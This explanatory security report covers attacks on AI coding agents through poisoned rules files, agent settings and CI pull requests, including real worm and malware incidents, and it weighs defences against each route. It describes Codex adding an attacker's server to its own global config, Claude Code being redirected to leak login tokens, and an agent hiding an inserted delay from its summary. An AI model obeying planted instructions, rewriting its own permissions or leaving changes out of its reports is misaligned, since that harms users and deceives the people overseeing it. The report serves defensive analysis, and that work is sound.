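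Nobody knows how the file got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a website. They showed that this can happen. A web page can start a download without a click, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save to Downloads without asking where to put each file. In Forever's test, the file arrived as the visitor left the page. The result depends on the browser and its settings, and a browser set to ask before every download would ask the user first.

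Operating systems ask for confirmation before running a program downloaded from the internet, but a text file does not trigger that check. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a trusted folder. However, as Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* points out, the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. That trust then extends to any files websites later put in the folder.

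The planted `AGENTS.md` was 13 KB long and resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length seems to have helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Given the full document, Codex began any task by adding a server called "project tools" to its own settings and then installing the package. It added the server to `~/.codex/config.toml`, which applies to the whole computer, so later sessions in unrelated projects also ran the attacker's command. Deleting `AGENTS.md` would not have removed that entry.

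Weizman and Samet report that Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, they used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. They ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine.

### What the 50% figure for Claude Code counts

The researchers wrote their own `CLAUDE.md` to test Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. In it, they asked the agent to save a setting that was supposedly for a company's internal gateway but actually sent Claude Code's requests to a server they controlled. Each request included the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account without running any code on the user's machine.

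Anthropic's earlier fix for CVE-2026-21852 made Claude Code wait for the trust dialog before using an address from the repository. This does not help when the agent writes the address afterwards.

Press accounts disagree about what happened in "about 50%" of the tests:

- Help Net Security applies the figure to the settings change. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex*, which relies on reporting by BleepingComputer, does the same.
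- Mynavi News applies it to Claude Code processing remote code.
- Clubic reports that Claude Code completed the whole chain in about half of the attempts.

The first reading is the most likely. Help Net Security gives a separate figure for running code during the same session, about a fifth of tests. In those cases, the file also got Claude Code to start a helper agent, which immediately connected through the attacker's server. Otherwise, the server could send commands only after the user restarted Claude Code in that folder. The 50% therefore measures how often the attack exposed a login token, while the 90% for Codex measures how often code ran, so the figures do not show that Codex was nearly twice as vulnerable to the same attack.

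Neither figure is easy to apply to a developer who uses the default settings. According to the third-party guide to its mid-2026 defaults, Codex normally asks for approval before it writes outside the project or uses the network. The attack required both, so either someone approved those steps, Codex was running with fewer restrictions, or the planted instructions got around the restrictions. Claude Code also normally asks a person to approve a settings change like this one, and Help Net Security does not report how the researchers answered.

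According to Forever's data, about half of its customers run agents in their Downloads folder at least sometimes, and more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Without the total number of sessions, these figures don't show how common the habit is. Forever also has a commercial interest in people believing this is dangerous, although its researchers say users can follow their advice without buying anything.

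### Is there really nothing to patch?

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. This is a fair description of why the agent reads the file. But obeying a project's instructions does not require unsupervised access to the agent's own settings, and other vendors have restricted that access:

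| Tool | File the agent changed | What the change did | When it took effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code | `.vscode/settings.json` | Turned off approval prompts | At once | August 2025 |
| Kiro | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Added an automatic task | When the folder next opened | Version 0.11 |
| Cursor | `.claude/settings.local.json` | Added a hook | At the end of the agent's turn | Version 3.0.0 |
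| Codex | `~/.codex/config.toml` | Added a server and its command | During the session and in later ones | None reported |
| Claude Code | Project settings | Sent requests to the attacker's server | Next session in the folder, or at once through a helper agent | None reported |

If Codex and Claude Code asked for approval in Forever's tests, their vendors had already taken the main precaution and a person overrode it. If not, the vendors had something to patch.

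OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have replied publicly. Clubic says both companies advise developers to start agents in the project's own folder and keep approvals and the sandbox on, but Help Net Security attributes very similar advice to Forever, so Clubic may have misattributed it. As of October 29, OpenAI had not answered a separate report that Forever sent in July about the browser built into Codex.

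In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, security testers used a malicious Go library that detected it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an `AGENTS.md` file for Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was editing and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI responded that this did not significantly raise the risk, because a malicious library can already run code. That is mostly right, since the library could have inserted the delay itself, but the rules file added a way to keep the agent from mentioning it.

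### Requiring approval for configuration changes

The usual fix is to protect configuration files. Before the agent writes a file, the editor checks the path against a list of sensitive locations. If the path matches, the editor shows the proposed change and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Cursor still documented such a rule in September 2026.

The rule has to cover every way of writing a file. The bulletin for Kiro describes a flaw in the file-writing tool, but a terminal command can also change a file such as `tasks.json`, so the sandbox has to block writes to protected files too. The protection should also stay in place when the mode changes. Backslash Security showed that a line planted in `AGENTS.md` could lead Codex to collect a developer's keys and tokens without an approval prompt. A patch has since stopped the payload it used, but Backslash says the underlying weakness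 remains because Codex's safeguards still depend on the mode it runs in.

A vendor can go further with the most dangerous settings and ignore them in any file the agent can normally write. Claude Code ignores `bypassPermissions` in project settings, so an agent cannot turn off its permission prompts there as Copilot could. The agent must then also be unable to change the user's own settings, because the Codex attack changed a file of that kind.

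An approval prompt still depends on the person who answers it. For example, "Use the company gateway" sounds reasonable to an employee whose company has one. But these prompts should be rare, because most requests for a chart or a bug fix give an agent no reason to change its own permissions.

### Why the list is hard to complete

An editor can list its own configuration files, but Cursor's flaw involved a file in another product's format. Embrace The Red warned of the same problem in 2025. Developers often use several agents on one project, and one agent could add an allowed command or an MCP server to another's settings. To prevent this, the first agent's editor would need a list of the files that every other installed tool reads, and those can change with each update or extension.

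A rule that names specific paths can also miss a malicious file stored elsewhere. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file stored as `.cursor/tasks.json`, which a rule naming only `.vscode/tasks.json` would have missed. Security engines failed to detect that file for several days, so scanning file contents is not a dependable substitute for a complete list of paths.

Rules files probably belong on the list too. Li and colleagues found that agents often copied an attacker's instruction into them. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), which plants attacks in bug reports and related material, measured a 79% success rate when `AGENTS.md` was the target. But developers also ask agents to write and update these files, so requiring approval would interrupt some legitimate work.

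Files other than configuration can also run. If an approved hook calls a script in the project, changing the script has the same effect as changing the hook. Cursor warns that when auto-reload is on, so that a program restarts whenever its code changes, an agent's edits may run before the developer can review them. Almost any source file would then belong on the list, and the editor would again have to ask about every edit.

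An alternative is to hold back all the agent's changes until someone has reviewed them. *YoloFS*, the file system proposed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, stages changes this way. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer user interactions than the baseline, and the agents succeeded just as often. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected their own mistakes in 8. Staging would keep a new hook or task from taking effect before the review, even if nobody had listed its file. The reviewer would still have to notice one harmful line among the changes.

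## Have attackers used these routes?

Attackers have used the first route, configuration that runs commands, against real victims. In a campaign linked to North Korea, attackers put automatic tasks in fake job tests. Worms have also added tasks and hooks to projects that developers already trusted. There is much less evidence about poisoned rules files. Attackers have planted them, but nobody appears to have confirmed a large loss caused by a rules file alone.

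Imperva, Oasis Security and Adversa AI ran their attacks on test machines, which shows that the attacks are possible but not that criminals use them. In the following cases, the attackers targeted people who had not agreed to a test.

| Case | What the attacker planted | Did an agent obey? | Known harm | Basis of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious Interview, 2025–2026 | Automatic task in a fake job test | No agent involved | Backdoors and stolen credentials | Intrusions at companies; analysis of the malware |
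| Miasma and related worms, 2026 | Automatic tasks, hooks and a Cursor rules file | Unknown for the rules file; the rest needs no agent | Stolen credentials; repositories taken offline | The planted files, but no count of infections |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Replacement `CLAUDE.md` | No, it refused twice | None from this file | Logs of both attempts |
| Cline, February 2026 | Instructions in the title of an issue report | Apparently | Unwanted software on about 4,000 systems | Press report |
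| Nx, August 2025 | Packages that called installed agents | Often, but seldom usefully | Secrets of over 1,700 users leaked, mostly without the agents' help | Maintainers' account; analysis of leaked data |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Destructive prompt in an official extension | No, the code failed | None reported | The vendor's own investigation |

### Fake job tests

Contagious Interview is a campaign of fake job interviews aimed at software developers. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026), published on March 11, traces the campaign back to at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies, hold technical discussions and then set a coding exercise. For the exercise, the candidate downloads a repository from GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. One repository was presented as a blockchain game.

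Originally, the malware was installed only if the candidate ran the project's code. In recent intrusions, the candidate only had to open the folder in VS Code and mark it as trusted, and an automatic task then fetched the malware. Xhaflaire (2026) described the same sequence on January 20 in *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code*, written for Jamf, a company that makes security software for Macs.

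On a Mac, the task started a background command that downloaded a JavaScript program and ran it. The program kept running even if the victim closed VS Code. It contacted the attackers' server every five seconds and ran any code the server sent back. On one infected system that Jamf monitored, more code arrived about eight minutes after the infection.

Microsoft most often observed OtterCookie, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access) first seen in September 2024. The attackers also used a simpler backdoor much like the one Jamf described. After installing either one, they often added a third, Invisible Ferret, to keep control of the machine. They recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied the clipboard. They also searched for password databases, cloud credentials, signing keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

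Microsoft found this activity on customers' systems, among developers at enterprise solution providers and media and communications firms. This is good evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory. But neither Microsoft nor Jamf reports how many victims there were.

VS Code showed these victims a trust prompt, and they accepted it. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) attributes the campaign's success to social engineering and professional trust rather than a technical vulnerability. A candidate who wants the job has a strong reason to cooperate, and declining to trust the folder may look like failing the test. Some developers therefore do trust malicious repositories, but the share who do can't be determined from this campaign, because a candidate who declines leaves no intrusion to investigate.

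The victims in both accounts used VS Code, so the campaign also doesn't show that Cursor's decision to leave Workspace Trust off caused harm. Microsoft advises investigators to look for suspicious commands started from Cursor as well, but it describes no Cursor victim. The same repository would probably have faced fewer checks in Cursor. Two weeks after Jamf's account, VS Code 1.109 turned automatic tasks off by default, so granting trust alone should no longer start the task in VS Code.

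### Worms in projects people already trust

A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself. In 2026, several worms used stolen developer accounts to add configuration files to repositories, so that the next person to open the project would run the malware too.

One of them, Mini Shai-Hulud, goes through every repository the victim's GitHub account can reach. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud weaponizes tasks.json files*, the worm writes an automatic task into up to fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each repository. It also adds a hook that runs when Claude Code starts a session, which catches developers who do not use VS Code. The task is a copy of one from an earlier campaign, called PolinRider or TasksJacker, which researchers had found in more than 1,900 public repositories. Nobody knows how many people opened those repositories.

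TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* explains that a spin-off called Miasma appeared after the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud released its code. On June 3, 2026, Miasma published 57 malicious packages on npm and also pushed changes directly to source repositories on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit to the library `mantine-datatable` that was labeled as a dependency update but added no dependencies. Instead, it added a 4.3 MB file and set up five developer tools, including Claude Code, to run it. The commit's title also contained a marker that makes CI servers skip their automatic checks.

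Two days later, the worm reached Microsoft's `Azure/durabletask` repository through a contributor's compromised account, according to *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists files that cover both routes: hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a task file for VS Code, and a rules file for Cursor that would load in every chat. The rules file contained an instruction for the agent to run an "initialization script", which was really a program for stealing credentials.

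This is the clearest known use of a poisoned rules file in an attack on real projects, and it closely resembles the planted line in `quickbars`. The accounts describe the file, but apparently none reports that an agent followed it. The same commit contained a task file, which Cursor can also read. Even if investigators found the malware on a Cursor user's computer, they would have to rule out the task before blaming the rules file.

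GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. One of them, `Azure/functions-action`, runs inside other people's CI jobs, and OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma reaches Azure* explains that jobs which depended on it stopped working. TechRadar describes all 73 as compromised, but Microsoft told TechCrunch that it had "temporarily removed some repositories" while it investigated, so the figure may include repositories that were offline only as a precaution.

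Mindgard had warned vendors in February about this kind of change to a trusted project, and Anthropic had cited code review as the safeguard. But Miasma pushed its commits directly to the repositories, so there was no pull request to review.

The technique spread further on August 4, when an attacker took over the GitHub account behind `keyv`, a family of npm packages, and used it to push a similar worm. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that the worm added five files to every branch it could reach. Backslash Security found that the automatic task in one wave of these attacks had the unremarkable name "Environment Setup".

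The worms can also outlast the infected repository. Tenable says Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma search the home directory for AI tool settings and add a hook there. Deleting the project would leave that hook in place.

Attackers can extend the approach to other products. Dataminr counted 15 coding tools, including Codex, Copilot and Kiro, among the targets in published code that is supposedly Miasma's, though this does not show that the worm has succeeded against each of them. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* analyzes one released copy of the code and lists poisoning AI tools' configuration as one of several attacks an operator can run with stolen credentials.

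### The attempt to replace a project's CLAUDE.md

The best-documented attempt by a real attacker to exploit a rules file took place on February 28, 2026, and failed. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, opened two pull requests at the open-source project `ambient-code/platform`. In *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity, a company that protects CI systems, Sharma (2026) reconstructed both attempts from the project's logs.

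The project used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. Its CI job downloaded the outsider's version of the files, including `CLAUDE.md`, and prompted Claude to read that file as the project's main instructions. In the first pull request, the attacker had replaced 109 lines of documentation with requests to add a message to the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. In the second, similar requests appeared as ordinary review guidelines.

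Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and warned the maintainers. The CI job also restricted Claude to a few GitHub commands, so it could not have changed the README even if it had obeyed. But it could post comments, so it was the model's refusal that prevented the fake approval.

Two refusals are weak evidence that the model would resist in ordinary use. Claude's task was to examine the pull request, which included deleting the real documentation. An agent in a newly cloned repository has no earlier version to compare against. When Wang and colleagues tested the same model in Claude Code, it often followed instructions in a poisoned rules file to use a lookalike package.

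Older techniques worked better for hackerbot-claw. Datadog, whose own repository was a target, counted 16 pull requests from the account across nine repositories between February 27 and March 2. In most of the projects Sharma examined, the account ran its code by exploiting mistakes in CI jobs. It stole a token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and someone then used it to make Trivy's repository private and delete years of releases.

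Attackers have also succeeded in giving an agent instructions without using a rules file. In February, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, attackers put a prompt injection in the title of an issue report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. The project used a Claude-based agent to sort such reports. The attackers stole a publishing token and released a version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on roughly 4,000 developers' systems within eight hours.

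### Malware that calls the agent itself

Attackers who already have a program running on a victim's computer can also use a coding agent to help them search that computer. On August 26, 2025, attackers did this through Nx, a set of tools for building software with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner (2025), writing for the maintainers in *S1ngularity*, explains that the attackers exploited a flaw in a CI job to steal the project's npm publishing token. They used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours.

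When a developer installed one of these versions, a script collected access tokens and environment variables. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, started any it found with approval checks off, and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. The developer's usual approval mode offered no protection, because the script set its own.

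Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined the leaked data and found that the agents often let the attackers down:

- About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools installed, and some of those installations lacked working credentials or credit.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
- Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
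- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Overall, the agents helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases. The attackers changed the prompt twice during the attack, and the agents refused more often when one version described the agent as an authorised penetration tester. Claude Code sometimes required approval before it would run without permission checks, and in those cases the script could not use it.

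The attack still did great harm. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and the leaks contained over 2,000 verified secrets. The files that the agents helped find contained fewer than 100. In a second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Nearly all of this harm came from ordinary credential theft and would have occurred on a machine without any AI tools.

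A month earlier, an attacker had put a prompt into Amazon's own Q Developer extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token with excessive permissions let the attacker add code to the extension's repository, and that Amazon then released this code in version 1.84.0. The prompt told Amazon Q to delete local files and cloud resources such as stored data, virtual servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

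The code contained a syntax error and never ran, so AWS concluded that it had changed nothing in customers' environments. AWS was assessing a compromise of its own product, but its explanation is specific, and no victim appears to have contradicted it.

Accounts differ on when AWS knew about the compromise. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to July 17 and the discovery to July 23, but AWSInsider cites a July 19 bulletin about the attempt. McLaughlin criticised AWS for slow disclosure in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

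In both incidents, the malicious instructions arrived inside software that developers had chosen to install. Workspace Trust and a careful reading of `AGENTS.md` would not have stopped either one.

### Why a successful attack would leave little trace

Suppose the agent follows the `AGENTS.md` in `quickbars` and runs the diagnostic script, which sends out a cloud token. Security software may record that the editor started a shell and the shell contacted an unfamiliar server, but agents routinely do similar things when they install packages and run tests. The theft changes no file in the project, and the agent may finish the chart as requested.

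Weeks later, someone uses the token from another computer. The company can see that the token leaked but may not know which machine it came from. Even if investigators find the right laptop, they need the session record to learn why the agent ran the script. By then, the developer may have deleted that record or downloaded a clean version of `AGENTS.md`.

Investigators ran into some of these difficulties in real cases. While Jamf was monitoring one Contagious Interview repository, the attackers changed the malware's address several times. At `ambient-code/platform`, Sharma could follow Claude's reasoning only because it was recorded in a separate job summary, as the ordinary build log did not show it. Nobody knows how the malicious `AGENTS.md` that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder got there.

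Victims can miss even a conspicuous attack. The Nx attackers published stolen secrets in public repositories, yet when Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, most said the contact was their first sign that they were affected. An attacker who kept the secrets private would be much harder to notice.

The lack of confirmed losses could also mean that attackers seldom depend on rules files. Once a developer has trusted a folder, a hook runs every time, while a model may refuse or ignore an instruction in a rules file. An attacker who can change the repository has little reason to rely on a rules file alone, and Miasma used both. The public record would look much the same whether such attacks were rare or just hard to detect.

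To confirm an attack through a poisoned rules file, investigators would need a copy of the file as it was at the time, a session record linking it to the command the agent ran, and evidence of what that command sent out. They would also have to rule out any task or hook in the same repository as the cause.

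## Which defences close which route, and at what cost?

Leaving an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode closes every route, but only because it keeps the agent off. Developers who want the agent's help have to assume it may follow an attacker's text, and limit what it can reach. The best way to do this is to run it in a disposable virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials. Reviewing rules files and training models to resist injection lower the odds of an attack but can't rule one out.

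In the table, "stopped" means the defence blocks the route when it works as designed. "Reduced" means attacks succeed less often or do less damage.

| Defence | Configuration that runs on opening | Text the model obeys | Changes to the agent's own settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Trust on, folder left restricted | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No agent, tasks or debugging |
| Workspace Trust on, folder trusted | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | A click for each new folder |
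| Automatic tasks off | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Developers start these tasks by hand |
| Disposable container or virtual machine | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Setup, memory and start-up time |
| Sandbox and network limits on the agent's commands | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Some commands need extra permission |
| No long-lived credentials on the machine | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | More frequent sign-ins |
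| Block or approval prompt for configuration edits | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | An occasional prompt or failed command |
| Review of rules and configuration files as code | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Reviewers' time |
| In CI, agent configuration only from the main branch | Stopped | Reduced | Untouched | New rules go untested until someone merges them |
| Model trained to resist injection | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Little for the developer |

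### Workspace Trust and automatic tasks

Workspace Trust stops helping in a folder once the developer has trusted that folder in order to use the agent, and trusting a parent folder also trusts everything inside it. Microsoft suggests keeping known projects under one parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another, with a name such as "ForEvaluation". The developer trusts all of the first folder but only individual projects in the second. The only extra effort is remembering to clone each project into the right folder.

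Turning off automatic tasks is an easy second layer of defence for folders the developer has trusted. It would stop the "prepare environment" task in `quickbars` and a task that an agent added later. It doesn't cover program paths, hooks or MCP servers. Microsoft warns that a project's MCP servers can start in VS Code without another prompt once the user trusts the folder.

Oasis Security also advises companies to search their repositories for tasks set to run when a project opens, and to watch for shells and unusual network requests just after someone opens a project. The search can find a planted task before it runs, but the monitoring only helps someone notice a theft sooner.

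### Settings for a whole organisation

A company can take these decisions away from individual developers. Cursor's *Deployment Patterns* describes a policy, `WorkspaceTrustEnabled`, that administrators send to employees' machines and that overrides the employees' own settings. On Linux, however, the policy file is in the user's home folder, where the user can edit it. If the file is missing or contains a syntax error, Cursor runs without any policy restrictions.

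VS Code keeps its Linux policy file in a system folder that only an administrator can change. But none of VS Code's listed enterprise policies covers Workspace Trust or automatic tasks, so a developer can still change those defaults. One listed policy does block a project's own instructions, hooks, skills and MCP servers, allowing only those from approved plugins. This should keep a poisoned `AGENTS.md` from loading automatically, although the agent could still open it as an ordinary file. Teams would also lose their own project rules until they repackaged them as plugins.

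On July 8, 2026, GitHub (2026) added support for delivering managed Copilot settings through the same device management tools. The settings can turn off the mode that allows every action and require a sandbox. They protect only the machines that receive them, as GitHub notes for settings distributed as a file.

VS Code's managed AI settings cover only Copilot. *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* states that Claude and Codex sessions in the editor cannot enforce these settings, so VS Code disables both agents when the settings apply. An administrator can re-enable them, but they then run without the managed permission and sandbox controls. A company that permits all three agents therefore has to configure and test three sets of controls. VS Code's documentation recommends trying a harmless action that the policy should block, because a setting can reach a machine without taking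 effect in every kind of session.

In VS Code, administrators can allow MCP servers by name or by exact command. Whoever writes the project's configuration chooses the name, so a rule that allows the name "linter" would also admit an attacker's server called "linter".

Claude Code has its own central settings, which developers cannot override. TrustFall relies on repositories being able to approve their own MCP servers, and a company can use these settings to prevent that. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI told Help Net Security that his company seldom finds the settings configured securely.

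### Disposable containers and virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a separate operating system inside the developer's computer. A container is lighter and shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. If `quickbars` runs its task or script in either one, it finds only the files the developer put there, and deleting the environment removes any setting the agent changed.

This works only if the environment is really separate. Docker's *Default security posture* shows that Docker's agent sandboxes shared the project folder with the host by default in 2026, so an agent's changes could later run outside the sandbox.

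Credentials are another gap, because Codespaces (GitHub's online development machines), like Dev Containers, can receive the user's keys. VS Code also automatically trusts a Codespace or an attached Docker container, so Restricted Mode does not protect the developer there. A container with forwarded keys can therefore be more dangerous than an untrusted folder on the developer's own machine.

Virtual machines have drawbacks that keep editors from using them for every command. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, writes that Cursor rejected them on the Mac because they started too slowly and used too much memory. Anthropic did use one for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that any failure while the virtual machine started made the whole product unusable, until the company moved the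 agent's main program outside it. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A command sandbox is less disruptive because it runs on the developer's normal system. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and about a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox in February 2026. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

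The two percentages measure different things in different groups of users, so they do not show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Both count interruptions rather than prevented attacks. They do show that a sandbox can make the tool more convenient, which few of the defences in the table do.

Zed has turned on a sandbox by default since version 1.14, but only for its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools. Zed says the exclusions include language servers, tasks, ordinary terminals and other companies' agents. The agent can also edit a build script from inside the sandbox, and the script runs without restrictions when the developer next builds the project in a normal terminal. Zed therefore describes sandboxing as one layer of defence.

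Several sandboxes needed security fixes in 2026, so developers also have to keep them up to date.

Data can still leave through an address that the network filter allows. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork in which a malicious file led Claude to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's service, using the attacker's account key. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact that service to work. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the current session's key. It concluded that allowing an address grants access to everything a program can do there.

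By that reasoning, Cursor's default network list is broad because it includes code hosts and cloud storage services where anyone can open an account. The attacker behind `quickbars` might therefore not need an unknown server. Cursor offers a stricter mode that drops the built-in list, but commands then fail when they need a package from a host the developer hasn't added.

A stranger's repository can also loosen Cursor's limits, because it can include its own project settings. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, a project's settings take priority over the user's, and Cursor combines the hosts that each one allows. A team administrator's list replaces the combined one. Someone working alone has no such list and should delete the project's `.cursor/sandbox.json` before starting the agent.

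### Keeping credentials off the machine

Any of the defences above can fail, and the damage then depends largely on which credentials the attacker finds. A token that expires in an hour, or can only read one repository, is much less useful to an attacker than a permanent key to a company's cloud account. Restricting credentials in this way is the only measure in the table that limits the damage from all three routes without having to recognise or contain an attack.

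An agent can do useful work without holding the real credential. In the web version of Claude Code, the Git program inside the sandbox has only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, including which branch it would change, before adding the real token. Codex's cloud version provides secrets during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

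In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft. The theft would also have achieved little if the file had contained no valuable keys.

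Short-lived credentials require more frequent sign-ins and some work to set up temporary tokens. They are also weak protection against a worm, which can use a token within seconds of stealing it. The agent still needs a login to its AI service, and an attacker who reaches the machine may be able to steal that too.

### Protecting settings from the agent

Vendors can block the agent from writing to its own controls. As of late 2026, sandboxed commands in Cursor could not change anything in `.vscode`, the JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude`, or the project's Git hooks. This would stop a command from adding an automatic task or turning off the sandbox for later commands.

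But the same sandbox allows writes to `.cursor/rules` and to the folders that hold skills and custom agents, and its list of protected paths doesn't include `AGENTS.md`. An agent that has followed an attacker's text once could therefore copy it into a rules file and follow it again in later sessions, as happened in Li and colleagues' tests.

VS Code's approval prompt for edits to sensitive files serves a similar purpose. Microsoft warns that the prompt does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that auto-approval modes can bypass it.

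Zed is stricter about the `.git` folder. Its agent can't write there or ask for permission to do so, which prevents a tired developer from approving a request by mistake. However, ordinary Git operations that write to this folder, such as saving a commit, will probably fail in the sandbox too.

### Reviewing rules files as code

A team can review changes to `AGENTS.md` as strictly as changes to its login code. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file assigns named people to particular paths, and a branch rule can require their approval before anyone merges changes to those paths. The assigned paths should include configuration such as `.vscode` and `.mcp.json`, any file that the rules files import, and `CODEOWNERS` itself.

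Owners help only if changes need their approval. The Miasma worm used a stolen account to push its changes directly, so a team also needs a rule that blocks direct pushes, even from administrators. Protecting only the main branch leaves the others open, and Mini Shai-Hulud wrote to up to fifty branches of a repository.

An automatic scan can catch invisible characters that a reviewer would miss. It reads the stored code points and rejects a change that contains tag characters, zero-width characters or bidirectional marks. It would catch the hidden "hi" in "Use tabs.", for example. A team may need exceptions for legitimate uses of these characters.

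A stricter scan allows only basic English letters, digits and punctuation. This also catches lookalike letters in web addresses, and it's practical for many rules files written in English. But it would reject a contributor's accented name, and a team that writes its rules in Japanese couldn't use it.

A character scan cannot detect what a sentence means. The line in `quickbars` that tells the agent to run a diagnostic script is plain English, so it would pass. A scan of the rules file would also miss a harmful change to that script, or instructions the script downloads later. Anthropic expects tools to rely more on classifiers that check such files when a session starts. These classifiers could flag a suspicious sentence, but they can make mistakes, and an attacker can test wording against them.

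Teams that copy rules from a public collection should pin them to the exact version they reviewed, so that they don't automatically receive later changes. Pinning doesn't help if that version was already poisoned, and it doesn't cover the other material an agent reads. Anthropic notes that the usual checks on software suppliers, such as fixed versions and signatures, address malicious code but not prompt injection.

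For projects a company doesn't control, Cursor's *Identity and Access Management* recommends reviewing the `.cursor` folder before committing it. Cursor also lets a team manage its rules from a central dashboard, where a repository's contributors can't edit them.

These defences protect a team's own projects. A developer has no reason to trust the owners of a stranger's repository, so the editor should not load its rules files until the user trusts the folder. VS Code does this by keeping its agents off until then. The delay is a minor inconvenience, but it only helps if someone reads the files before granting trust.

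### Outside pull requests in continuous integration

A CI job that reviews a pull request should load the agent's instructions and settings from the main branch, which the maintainers have accepted, rather than from the pull request. Otherwise, an outsider can write the instructions for the agent reviewing their own code, and can name programs for the CI machine to run. hackerbot-claw tried this with a `CLAUDE.md`, and Adversa AI's test succeeded with a `.mcp.json`.

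A safer job loads `CLAUDE.md`, `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json` from the main branch, and gives the agent the outsider's changes only as text to examine. Those changes can still contain a prompt injection, so the job should have no publishing keys, and the agent should have only the tools it needs to read code and post a comment. For its own cloud automations, Microsoft recommends limiting the available tools and allowing only people with write access to trigger a run.

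This slightly inconveniences honest contributors who propose a better `CLAUDE.md`, because they cannot see how the review agent behaves with it until a maintainer merges the change or tests it separately.

### Models trained to resist injection

Vendors also train models to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The success rate was 5% to 6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adjust each one.

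Repetition alone could explain that rise. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. The higher figure is probably the better guide to the risk from a poisoned repository, since an attacker can refine the text on their own copy of a tool before publishing it.

Neither figure transfers directly to rules files, because those are supposed to contain instructions. Claude Code obeyed poisoned rules files far more often in Wang and colleagues' tests, though they used a different Anthropic model and a different kind of attack. The phishing exercise also suggests that poisoned rules files are more likely to be obeyed, because Claude barely resisted when the instruction appeared to come from its user, and Claude Code and Codex both deliver a project's rules in the user's role.

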